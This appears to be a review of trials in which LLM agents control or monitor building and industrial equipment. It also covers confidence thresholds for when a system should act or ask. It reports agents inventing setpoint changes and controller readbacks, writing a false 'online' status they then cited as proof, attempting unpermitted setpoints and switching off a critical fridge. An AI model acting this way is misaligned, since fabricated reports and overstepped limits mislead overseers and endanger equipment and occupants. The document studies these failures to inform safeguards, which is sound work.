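- 15 named a setpoint that the run did not allow: the chilled water 11 times, the drying rotor three times and the fan once.
- 9 exceeded the cumulative limit on change.
- 1 exceeded the maximum step.

That is 41% of commands, but it isn't an error rate, since the agent could only find the permitted setpoint by trying. The chilled-water commands were sensible, because the plant's documentation recommends adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air, and a good engineer might have done the same. An agent that knows a plant well will try to adjust everything connected to its goal, including equipment that nobody meant to put under its control.

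The cumulative limit caused trouble partly because the researchers asked for 0.6 °C of warming in the chamber, but the limit allowed the supply air to change by only 3 °C in total, enough to warm the chamber by about 0.5 °C. The agent could still have reached the lower part of the band and stopped, but in the run that ended early, it kept requesting more.

The live runs did not test the layer's rule that protects a technician who is adjusting the same equipment, because no person sent commands to the plant during any of them.

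### Reports of changes that never happened

In one temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes. Over the same period it reported five setpoint changes, and for four of them it gave a value supposedly read back from the controller. Twice, a reading showed that the setpoint had not moved, and the agent attributed this to the plant.

A supervisor who read only those messages would have seen a careful operator making small, confirmed changes to a plant that wasn't responding, and would naturally have sent a technician to look for a fault in the controller. Asking the agent for confirmation would not have helped, because it had already invented the earlier confirmations. The safety layer's log would have revealed the problem in seconds, because it contained no commands for those three hours.

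Joo and Kim found that at least four of the 14 runs included reports of changes that had not been made. Only two runs missed the band, so at least two of the runs with false reports still reached it. A supervisor therefore can't treat a good result as evidence that the report is true.

The share of unsupported claims varied a lot between models. In GLM-5.2's runs, between 24% and 68% of factual claims lacked support in the readings and tool outputs available at that point. For gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data in every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. That model was also one of the two judges that scored the claims, but the two judges' scores for each run were almost perfectly correlated. Joo and Kim also tried placing the current readings in GLM-5.2's prompt and asking again whenever it answered without using a tool. In the two runs with this change, 31% to 38% of claims were unsupported,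 compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without it, but the two runs were also shorter. A better model and a better prompt both seem to help, but neither made the reports reliable enough to serve as the record.

### Replaying the plant's past incidents

Joo and Kim also built nine tasks from the plant's records, in which the agents could read data but not change anything. Five asked for an interpretation of the display at a given moment, such as a humidity reading whose label suggests the wrong location. The other four asked for a diagnosis of a real incident:

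- an oscillating drying unit
- a drying unit that kept stopping itself
- a series of setpoint changes from outside the agent's server
- a chain of shutdowns at low airflow

Each task contained a trap in the form of a plausible wrong answer. The unit that kept stopping did so because of its own automatic logic, but a fault was a plausible explanation.

Four open-weight models took part, the smallest with 9 billion parameters. Given only the names and units of the measurements, they avoided the main trap in about 60% of trials. A written description of the plant, about 45,000 characters long, raised this to 80%. The smallest model with the description scored higher overall than the largest model without it.

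The models improved most when the description stated the answer. In the three tasks where it did, they avoided the trap 45 to 70 percentage points more often. In two diagnosis tasks, the description lacked the relevant lesson, and the changes were +13 and −3 points. These results show that models use the information they are given, but provide little evidence that they can diagnose an unfamiliar fault. An LLM scored the answers, and the human check of its scoring covered only seven trials.

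The agents' performance also depended on where the knowledge was stored. The operators' journal recorded lessons from past incidents, and in one version of the test the agents could search it. They used the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. When the researchers removed the lesson about the oscillating unit from the prompt and left it in the journal, the average score for that task fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Mostly, the agents no longer mentioned the fix, which was to switch the unit from automatic to manual. Somebody has to decide which lessons go into the prompt and keep them current, which is the sort of new work Dekker and Woods expected automation to create.

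### Other trials on real equipment

Two laboratory projects from 2026 also gave agents real instruments. *LoopHIL* (2026) describes software that lets agents build and test wireless links on radio hardware with no human in the loop. The software provides well-defined tools, measuring instruments, staged checks and safety limits written in code. Agents completed 79% of the tasks with it and 54% with the baseline set-up. On the hardest task, the figures were 83% and 17%. Small models often reported results that they had not measured, much as GLM-5.2 did in Korea.

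*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes AI agents operating a microscope that images surfaces with an extremely sharp tip. The tip needs conditioning before it gives good measurements, and the agents learned the procedure under human guidance. At first they had to ask permission before acting, but the researchers later relaxed this requirement. In two runs, too few to estimate a success rate, the agents then produced a usable tip with no help beyond the opening prompt. In other cases they failed to identify the underlying problem and needed more information or physical intervention from a person.

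### Trials in simulators

Simulators let researchers test emergencies they couldn't responsibly create. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested nine models in 810 simulated power cuts. The home-automation software, Home Assistant, was real, but the car charger, fridge and other devices were simulated. After each cut, some devices came back switched off, wrongly set or unreachable, and the agent had to restore them. With the researchers' original prompt, the best model fixed 96% of the faults and the worst fixed 20%.

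Some of the failures would have been serious in a real home. One model turned off a fridge that the system had labelled critical. Another could not bring a television's smart plug back online, so it sent a message that marked the plug as "online", then used that status as proof that the plug was working. This is worse than a false report, because a supervisor who checked Home Assistant would have found the same false status there. Home Assistant could not serve as an independent record because the agent could write to it.

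Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also used software to rewrite the prompt to try to improve performance. For one of the strongest models, the charge left in the car's battery after an outage rose from 20% to 28%, but the share of critical demand met fell from 84% to 62%. Six of the nine models showed this trade-off. A household that looked only at the battery would have seen an improvement, although the charge was still below the 30% that the researchers set aside for an evacuation.

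One of the better arguments for letting a model act in manufacturing comes from a simulation. Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) simulated a small factory that places wooden blocks on plates, and ran nine production challenges ten times each, in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*. A single agent in charge of everything solved 93% on average, and so did a group of agents that messaged one another. In one challenge, a conveyor reported success although nothing had moved. A third design, with one agent coordinating the others, routed the plates around the blockage in all ten runs. Nobody had programmed a response to that fault, and a conventional program can handle only the faults its programmers anticipated. But the simulator tracked every plate accurately, and a real factory would need sensors to detect that the plate hadn't moved.

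Simulation is especially attractive in agriculture because one real trial can take a whole season. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) had agents manage irrigation and fertiliser for a simulated 241-day wheat crop. The agents performed about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning (repeated trial and error), and better when the researchers changed the location, soil and weather. *Mímir* (2026), also without a field trial, reports about 51% less irrigation than a replay of the historical schedule.

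*SlowLab* (2026) compared its greenhouse simulator with records from real greenhouses, using error limits fixed in advance. The simulator met the limit for carbon dioxide but not for temperature or humidity. Its typical temperature error was 2.6 °C, and the limit was about 2.0 °C. For comparison, the target band in the Korean temperature runs was 0.6 °C wide.

### How close the technology is to routine use

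Neubauer and colleagues rated the readiness of the 66 heating and ventilation studies they reviewed. They rated none "ready-now" and three "near-term". The other 63 met neither standard and were rated "research-only". A study counted as "ready-now" only if people had used the system repeatedly or over a long period in normal operation, under human oversight and without giving the LLM autonomous authority over safety-critical actions. "Near-term" meant that the system had been shown to do its intended job but still needed more field testing, integration or clearer governance.

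Two of the three near-term studies describe the same Yokohama experiment. The third, co-written by members of the review team, describes a system that extracts information from building documents and doesn't control anything. The near-term evidence for control therefore comes from one office. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation.

The definition of readiness excludes any system with autonomous control in a high-risk role, however well it performs. This exclusion did not change any of the ratings, because the review contains no such system and no study reported sustained operation of any kind.

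The review also lags behind current models. It covers peer-reviewed papers indexed by 31 March 2026, and peer review is slow. Sawada and colleagues ran GPT-4 in early 2024 and published in June 2025. GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o are the most common models in the review, and the Korean study came too late to be included. Newer models may well choose better settings and report more accurately, as gpt-5.6-sol did. But a better model would still lack months of operation in real buildings, so Neubauer and colleagues are right to make field testing the condition for promotion.

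They also propose a minimum package for any LLM used in heating and ventilation:

- Trusted documents, building data or logs that the model retrieves and bases its output on
- Human review before anything that could affect safety takes effect
- Hard-coded safety limits outside the model
- A fallback controller or operator override that works when the model doesn't
- A log of prompts, retrieved sources, outputs and overrides
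- Testing on real building data before deployment

This list is sensible, but it is unclear whether the Yokohama trial would have met it. The trial's range of 18 to 26 °C was an instruction in the prompt, which a model can fail to follow, so the operators had to catch any setting outside that range.

The Korean results suggest two changes. Retrieval helps little if the model decides when to search, so the software should fetch the relevant documents itself or put the important lessons in the prompt. A log of only the model's outputs would have included five setpoint changes that never took place, so every command that reached the equipment should also be logged, somewhere the agent cannot edit.

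## Is it safer to let the model only watch and advise?

When a model only watches and advises, it reads the sensors, points out problems and suggests what to do, and a person decides. It can still fail by not reporting a problem, which leaves the person with no warning to act on. Limiting models to this role seems natural because agents have reported changes that never happened and tried to adjust equipment they had no permission to touch. The usual argument for the arrangement is that a bad suggestion does no harm until somebody acts on it.

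### A drifting sensor in a timber kiln

Sawmills dry boards in kilns, where humidity matters because wood that dries too fast can crack. RISE, a Swedish research institute, had AI agents monitor the kiln of a simulated sawmill. According to the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, the agents had to watch the drying, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. The humidity sensor's readings then drifted gradually away from the true value. None of the tested models identified the fault. The wrong readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

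The experiment is part of OTTO, a project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT. Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026) lists the project as running from April 2026 to April 2029, so the experiment probably used fairly recent models.

The agents could request actions, so the test wasn't limited to watching and advising. But requiring a person to approve every action would not have saved the timber, because the agents didn't recognise the fault and so had no reason to request a repair.

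Sensor drift is hard to notice because every reading looks believable. A sensor that breaks outright may report a humidity of 140%, which a simple rule can catch. But if a sensor reads five percentage points too high and the kiln's controller uses it to hold the air at 60%, the controller will dry the air to 55% while the display shows 60%. To find the fault, a monitor has to compare the reading with something else, such as a second sensor or the moisture content of the boards.

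RISE is responding by giving agents more context. A temperature of 50 °C is normal in a timber kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system, so the institute is developing ways to attach a description to each measurement that states what it is, where the sensor sits, its unit, and which values are reasonable. This should prevent crude misreadings, but it would not be enough in the example above, because 60% is the value everyone expects. The description would also have to list which other readings should agree with the humidity. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, says that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see, and for some faults the solution may simply be to add another sensor.

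Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or give the number of runs. It also doesn't compare the models with a conventional alarm or an experienced kiln operator, either of which might have missed the drift too. So the experiment is weak evidence that models are worse than the alternatives, but it is a good reason not to treat the absence of a warning as proof that the equipment is fine.

An agent handled a faulty sensor better in a study that Neubauer and colleagues describe. Researchers added a constant error, or bias, to a sensor's readings in a real laboratory heating and cooling system. The agent, which used GPT-4o, had ready-made software tools and a digital twin, a simulation of the real equipment. After the agent corrected for the bias, the twin's typical temperature error fell from 1.04 °C to 0.30 °C. The agent had an independent prediction to compare with the sensor and tools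 suited to the job. These advantages probably matter more than the choice of model.

### Near-perfect diagnosis, for one kind of machine

Models perform much better when researchers have trained them on examples of known faults. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, which Neubauer and colleagues review, GPT-3.5 had to identify faults in air handling units, the machines that filter, heat or cool air and blow it into a building. Its accuracy on a standard test dataset was 29.5%. The researchers then fine-tuned it by training it further on readings labelled with the correct fault. Accuracy rose to nearly 100%, and it stayed above 98% on data from air handling units new to the model.

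The gain did not carry over to other equipment, so the researchers had to fine-tune the model again for chillers and for the boxes that regulate airflow to individual rooms. Fine-tuning takes labelled examples, which most buildings don't have. *Artificial Intelligence for HVAC Diagnostics*, an article from the Brains4Buildings research project, points out that building data arrive without labels, so somebody has to identify and mark each type of fault before training can start.

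GPT-3.5 is from the generation of models behind the first ChatGPT in 2022, so the 29.5% is weak evidence of what a model without fine-tuning would score today. Later studies in the review used GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. One of them mined a real office's records for rules about which readings go together, then used a map of the equipment to discard more than 95% of the candidate rules. With GPT-4o and a store of reference documents, this system reached 89.1% accuracy, the best result among the five models tested. The model did not have to read raw numbers, which may be why the system worked without fine-tuning.

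LLMs have so far done less well at writing the diagnostic software. *Leveraging LLM for P&ID-based Automated Code Generation in HVAC Fault Detection* describes a system that reads an engineer's diagram of the pipes and instruments and writes code for a Bayesian network, which calculates how probable each fault is given the symptoms. The code ran and the symptoms were reasonable, but in the experiments the network correctly identified only one fault, a stuck supply fan. An engineer who reviewed the list of symptoms might well have approved it.

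Studies of diagnosis use better data than studies of control, which are mostly simulated. Of the nine diagnosis studies in the review, six used records from real buildings and only one relied entirely on simulation. But none of the nine used a model in a building's daily operation, where manuals are out of date and nobody knows the correct diagnosis beforehand.

### The right fault for the wrong reason

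Neubauer and colleagues also warn that a model can be highly accurate and still reason inconsistently. This matters because knowing what is broken often isn't enough for a technician to plan a repair.

Suppose a model correctly reports that an outdoor-air damper is stuck but wrongly attributes this to a burnt-out motor. The motor is fine, but the rod connecting it to the damper has slipped. The technician orders a motor, waits a week and fits it, and the damper still doesn't move. Given only a "damper stuck" alarm, the technician would have checked the whole mechanism. The explanation made the advice worse, and it was persuasive partly because the damper really was stuck.

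The mistake can also persist after the repair. If the work order records the model's wrong guess of a burnt-out motor, and the software later puts old work orders into the prompt, the model will receive that guess as part of the building's history.

Fine-tuning on labels does little to prevent this. It rewards the model for naming the correct fault, but it doesn't correct bad explanations unless the examples also contain checked ones. A test that scores only the label will give a perfect score to a model that names every fault correctly but explains them wrongly.

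The risk is greatest for equipment missing from the training data. None of the 66 studies in the review covers faults in heat pumps. In winter, a heat pump regularly reverses for a few minutes to melt ice from its outdoor coil, and its temperatures swing sharply during that time. A model trained only on chillers and air handling units could describe this as a refrigerant problem. Neubauer and colleagues expect such plausible but physically wrong explanations if people apply existing fault libraries to heat pumps.

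A technician can guard against a wrong reason from the model by asking it for a claim they can check. "The motor has burnt out" is hard to judge from a screen, but a technician can take a minute to measure whether "the motor draws no current when the controller signals it to open".

### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

Even a monitor with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one checks 10,000 readings a day, of which 10 show real faults. It catches 95% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the normal readings:

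real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 0.087

The operator gets about 109 alarms a day, and about 9 in 100 are real. The rest are false because normal readings outnumber faulty ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on normal readings produces many alarms.

This comes to an alarm every 13 minutes, day and night. At five minutes each, checking them all would take nine hours a day. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that any ten alarms in a row will all be false. After a few such runs, an operator will reasonably begin to doubt the next alarm, check it later, or silence it. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 91% of the time but would miss every fault the monitor had found.

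Studies most often report accuracy, which doesn't reveal the problem. This monitor classifies 99% of readings correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.9% of them.

The table shows what happens to the alarms if the monitor changes.

| Faults caught | Normal readings wrongly flagged | Alarms per day | Share that are real | Faults missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
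| 95% | 1% | 109 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1% | 110 | 9% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 49% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 18 | 44% | 2 |

Catching every fault barely changes what the operator experiences, while cutting false flags to a tenth makes about half of the alarms real. A buyer may get the result in the last row, because the easy way to reduce false alarms is to make the monitor less sensitive, which also makes it miss more faults. Whether 18 alarms and two missed faults are better than 109 alarms and half a missed fault depends on how much harm the faults can do. The quieter monitor is clearly better for a dirty filter, but most people would accept the extra alarms for a gas leak.

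Another remedy is to sound the alarm only after two suspicious readings in a row. If errors were independent, only about one normal pair in 10,000 would trigger an alarm. In practice, a false alarm usually has a lasting cause, such as sunlight on a thermometer, so the second reading will often be wrong too.

*Artificial Intelligence for HVAC Diagnostics* notes that fixed rules still dominate fault detection in practice, although critics often blame them for too many false alarms. An LLM could help by grouping alarms that share a cause, or by checking the maintenance log before alerting anyone. It could also make the problem worse by attaching a fluent explanation to every false alarm, since an explanation takes longer to dismiss than a flashing light. False alarms are also likely to outnumber real ones for a home camera that describes what it sees, because almost everyone who walks up to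 a front door has a good reason to be there.

### What advice is good for

The case for an advisory model is strongest when it answers a person's questions. Neubauer and colleagues say that most facility teams lack the expertise to resolve faults and tune their systems. They think assistants that answer from a building's own documents deserve trials soon, under human supervision. In one study they review, a chiller assistant with an improved search of maintenance manuals produced 31% fewer hallucinations than a standard design, though the assistant still depends on the manuals being complete and up to date.

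Advice can also come from simulations. Joseph, Skjetne and Vachaparambil (2025) argue in *Agentic workflows for simulation-driven decision support* that simulation tools often remain inaccessible to operators and metallurgists, the people who need them most. An assistant that runs simulations on request lets an operator try a change without touching the furnace.

The industrial agents that TechTarget describes also give more useful advice if they can check the stock of spare parts or see which technicians are already working nearby.

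In all these uses the person has time to think and can often check the answer, for instance by opening the manual at the page the model cites. Slow responses also matter less. Neubauer and colleagues report that fault-diagnosis agents take seconds to minutes to respond, which is acceptable for reviewing yesterday's records but not for real-time monitoring. Without write access, the model can't move a valve directly, even if it hallucinates or follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a work order.

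When a model is monitoring equipment rather than answering questions, the operator has no answer to check, and a missed fault looks exactly like a normal day. Companies may still see monitoring as the safe part to hand over. Intel's *From Automation to Autonomy* describes facilities in which AI carries out routine pattern recognition and forecasting while people stay in the loop for judgment and safety. This arrangement is less cautious than it sounds, because the agents in the kiln failed to recognise a pattern, and the people responsible for safety can only use their judgment on problems they hear about.

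### When advice becomes control

A model can control a decision without access to an actuator. This is clearest when an operator sees only the model's summary. If the summary omits a warning sign, such as a smell of smoke, the kiln will appear to be running well and the operator won't stop it.

Advice also becomes control when rejecting it is impractical. An operator with 109 alarms and five minutes may follow whatever the model recommends. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, makes this more likely. A 99% acceptance rate doesn't show whether advice has become control, since excellent advice would produce the same figure. The share of wrong recommendations that operators rejected is more informative.

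Sometimes the software acts on the advice itself. An agent that assigns technicians can affect machinery without operating it, because sending the only electrician to one pump leaves another unrepaired. In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents for monitoring industrial control systems. According to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*, the agents are to "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while personnel stay in control of critical decisions. Initiating an action is control rather than advice, and much depends on who decides which decisions are critical. The IEEE Computer Society describes the path from passive dashboard to autonomous control as a slow progression, so a plant may reach autonomous control without anyone formally handing it over.

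Removing the model's write access is therefore worthwhile because it rules out a sudden wrong command, but a model that only monitors should still be tested. A plant can shift a sensor's readings in a simulation or a copy of the data, as RISE did, to see whether the model detects the change. It should also keep its existing alarms after adding the model, and give operators at least one view of the process that doesn't depend on the model. In the kiln, a second humidity sensor with its own alarm would be enough.

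## When should the system act, and when should it ask?

A system with permission to act can still check with a person first. Without ever checking, it will eventually make a mistake, such as unlocking a door that should have stayed locked, but asking about everything would save people little work. Whether it should ask depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how much harm it could do, and whether asking would prevent that harm.

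### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the choice between acting and asking as a problem in decision theory. Horvitz was working at Microsoft Research on LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

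Horvitz gives every outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formula for doing nothing has the same form. The two are equal at a threshold p*:

p* = cost of an unwanted action / (cost of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one)

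The system should act when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is above the threshold p*. If an unwanted appointment harms the user three times as much as a wanted one helps, p* is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

Asking usually annoys the user less than an unwanted action, but helps less than immediately doing what the user wants. It therefore tends to be best when the probability that the user wants the action is in a middle range. The system should do nothing below this range and act above it. Both limits of the range depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more damage when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the system does nothing, so the system should act more readily.

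Horvitz also recommended that a system do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. A heating agent could likewise change the setpoint by half a degree and wait for the user's reaction.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) applies this approach to current agents, which can stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering a suggestion or draft that the user can reject. The calculation subtracts penalties for interrupting, asking questions, reducing privacy, taking wrong actions and reversing them. It also caps each kind of penalty, so a household could limit the number of questions per day.

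### What a question is worth

In LookOut, the uncertainty was about what the user wanted, so the user could resolve it by answering a question. Physical actions can also be wrong because a sensor has drifted or the model has confused two rooms, and the person asked may not notice the error. A rule for when a system should ask before controlling equipment therefore has to account for how likely asking is to prevent a mistake.

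Let e be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, H the harm if it is, d the chance that the person catches the error, and C the cost of asking, including the delay. If the system acts without asking, the expected harm is e × H. If it asks, the expected cost is C + e × (1 − d) × H, because some errors still get through. Asking is cheaper when

e × d × H > C

or, equivalently, when e is greater than C / (d × H).

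Suppose a question costs €0.20, about half a minute of someone's time at €24 an hour.

| Action | Harm if wrong (H) | Chance of catching the error (d) | Ask if the chance of error (e) is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the thermostat | €2 | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| Unlock the door | €2,000 | 0.8 | 0.0125% |
| Change the thermostat | €2 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Unlock the door | €2,000 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

If the person is attentive, the system should ask about the thermostat when the chance of a mistake is more than one in eight, and about the door when it is more than one in 8,000. If d falls to 0.1, as it might after someone has approved hundreds of requests, asking about the thermostat is never worthwhile, because the chance of a mistake would have to exceed 100%. Asking about the door can still be worthwhile, but it removes only a tenth of the expected harm, so the door also needs some other protection.

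*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a threshold for LLM agents that hand decisions to a person. The agent should act only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − C/H, which is the rule above with d = 1. For the thermostat, assuming a perfect supervisor only moves the threshold from 12.5% to 10%. The assumption matters much more when the real d is 0.1, because the system then keeps asking questions that aren't worth the interruption.

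### Refusals and emergencies

People sometimes refuse actions that were correct. If they do so with probability r, and the action would have been worth B, asking pays when

e × d × H > C + (1 − e) × r × B

With a 5% chance of a wrong refusal and a benefit of €1, the thermostat threshold rises from 12.5% to about 15%. The correction is small for heating, but it would be larger for someone who habitually presses "no".

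In an emergency, waiting causes harm. Suppose a model detects what looks like a burst pipe and can close the main water valve. The leak does €50 of damage a minute and people take ten minutes to reply, so asking costs €500 if the leak is real. Closing the valve unnecessarily costs €20 in disruption. With d at 0.8, asking is better than acting only if the chance of a false alarm is above about 97%, so the system should close the valve and tell someone afterwards.

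The choice is harder when both acting and waiting could do serious harm. Unlocking the doors during a fire helps people escape, but unlocking them on a false alarm leaves the house open. Sometimes the system can take a low-risk temporary action while it asks. If an oven has been on for hours and nobody seems to be at home, turning it off will probably do no worse than delay a meal, so the system can turn it off and send a message.

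### Estimating the chance of error

All of this assumes the system has a good estimate of e. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but the answer is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the actions the model rates at 90% are right. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a constant bias in the estimate raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. For example, a model that reports a 5% chance of error when the true chance is 20% would never ask the thermostat questions that the rule requires.

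Agents need more than one confidence estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which an agent's confidence about whether to use a tool and its confidence in the final answer were wrong in different directions, so a single correction can't fix both. For example, an agent might be too sure that the heating needs changing and not sure enough that 21 °C is the right setting.

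*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model score its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in the action. This is practical because the two problems need different remedies. A resident can say which bedroom they meant but usually can't say whether a valve will open, so the system should check a sensor for the valve.

A system can also ask a stronger model for help instead of a person. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model continually estimates whether it will succeed and hands the task to a stronger model when that seems worthwhile. In simulation, the method works only when the estimates are calibrated. The paper leaves open whether the signals from current LLMs are good enough.

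Even careful record-keeping doesn't help much with rare, serious errors. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes fewer than one error in 8,000 decisions to unlock a door, a tester would need about 24,000 decisions without a mistake. A household that unlocks its door ten times a day would take more than six years to reach that number, and the model would probably change several times in that time. Asking every time therefore makes more sense for a door than relying on an estimate of the error rate e.

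### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a list of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask a person. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one on it.

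Their method, called KnowNo, works like this for a single decision:

1. The researchers choose a success rate, such as 85%, and collect 400 example situations. They label the correct next action in each.
2. For each situation, an LLM writes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option for "not listed here". The LLM then treats these as a multiple-choice question, and its probability for each letter becomes that option's score.
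3. The software subtracts the correct option's score from 1. A high result means that the LLM gave the right action a low score.
4. It sorts the 400 results and takes the one at position 341, which is 401 × 0.85 rounded up. Call this value q.
5. In a new situation, it keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q.
6. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot.

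Suppose q is 0.7, so options need a score of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both stay on the list and the robot asks. If they score 0.9 and 0.05, the robot puts the plastic bowl in without asking.

The method works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its result from step 3 is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 positions among theirs. It therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of being no higher than q, and when it is, the correct option is on the list. In practice, Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky set of examples. For tasks with several steps, they used the correct action's lowest score at any step.

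This works even if the LLM's scores aren't calibrated. Poor scores make the lists longer, so the robot asks more often. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters, still reached the target, but it needed help in 86% of the kitchen trials, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

With PaLM 2 and human help, the kitchen robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It completed the task in only 76%, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes the robot can carry it out. In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. It chose correctly in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%, but asked at least one question in 92%. These tasks were ambiguous by design and the models are now old, so a current system should need less help in an ordinary kitchen.

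*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) explains why a method like this is useful even though it can't verify any single action. The robot can't find out by itself which bowl the user means, but it can limit how often it gets such choices wrong.

### Fewer questions, and where the guarantee fails

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tuned a small model so that its lists would more often contain a single option. They tested it on missions in a simulated grid world, such as putting one object next to another. At a target of 95%, the model asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% before any fine-tuning.

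The same model shows how quickly questions increase as the target rises:

| Target success rate | Steps with a question | Missions completed without any question |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Raising the target from 95% to 96% increases the number of questions by more than a third. People would want far stricter targets than any of these for a door lock.

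With 400 examples, the lowest failure rate that KnowNo can guarantee is 1 in 401, or about 0.25%. This is 20 times the error probability at which it was worth asking about the door. If the required rate is any lower, KnowNo keeps every option on the list, so the system asks every time.

The guarantee is also an average over all situations, and it does not account for how harmful a mistake is. A robot could reach 85% by handling every plastic bowl correctly and putting every metal one in the microwave. An engineer can reduce this problem by calibrating dangerous actions separately, but then each group of actions needs its own examples. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person always answers correctly, so the guarantee does not cover someone who absent-mindedly picks the metal bowl.

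The most important condition is that new situations resemble the examples. *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of when robots should call for help, notes that the guarantee formally holds only if the data for tuning, calibration and testing come from the same distribution. It can still hold by luck after some changes. When Wang and colleagues moved their model to a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, it still succeeded in 98.1% of 80 missions.

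A less visible change, in how a model is run, can do more damage. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on difficult multiple-choice questions, with a target of having the right answer in the list 90% of the time. The tests kept the models and the type of question the same and changed only two settings. These were temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. When the settings matched those used for calibration, the list contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When they didn't match, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%.

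Some mismatches did little harm, and some even made the lists too cautious. But a company that runs models in the cloud can change these settings to save money, and a building operator who rents the model may never find out and would still have a certificate for 90%. Anyone who relies on this method should require fixed settings by contract or recalibrate after every change.

### Asking in the home

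People at home often give vague instructions, and a system can sometimes resolve them without asking. *SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and four universities, tests LLMs on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices, and 150 of the tasks involve ambiguous requests. If someone complains that the dining room "feels like a steamer", the right response could be to cool the room or to ask what they want. "Use the oven to heat up my lunch" doesn't include a cooking time, so the system should ask for one.

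Thirteen models did the tasks in two ways. In one, they received a summary of the home and had to respond in a single step. In the other, they could inspect devices and act step by step.

| Model | Ambiguous requests, single step | Ambiguous requests, step by step | Simple commands, single step | Simple commands, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 93.3% |
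| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% | 91.3% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.3% | 85.3% | 79.3% | 87.3% |

Working step by step helped three of these four models much more with ambiguous requests than with simple commands. A system should check what it can before it asks, because reading a thermometer is far less disruptive than interrupting someone. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to respond in a single step, it tended to act on too little information. When it had tools, it more often made unnecessary checks.

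The benchmark doesn't weight errors by harm, so a mistake with a lamp counts as much as a mistake with an oven. It may even discourage caution. One task combines opening and relocking a stuck door lock with playing music and dimming a lamp. Success depends on the final state of the devices, so an agent that stopped to ask for confirmation before operating the lock would probably fail.

The models did worst at setting up automatic rules, such as starting the vacuum cleaner every afternoon if the kitchen is hot. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall average but got only 64% of these right when working step by step. Mistakes in rules also do more harm because they repeat. If a wrong thermostat rule does €2 of harm a day and nobody notices for a month, H is €60, and the threshold for asking falls from 12.5% to about 0.4%. A system should therefore nearly always ask before setting up a new rule,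 even if it would make the same change once without asking.

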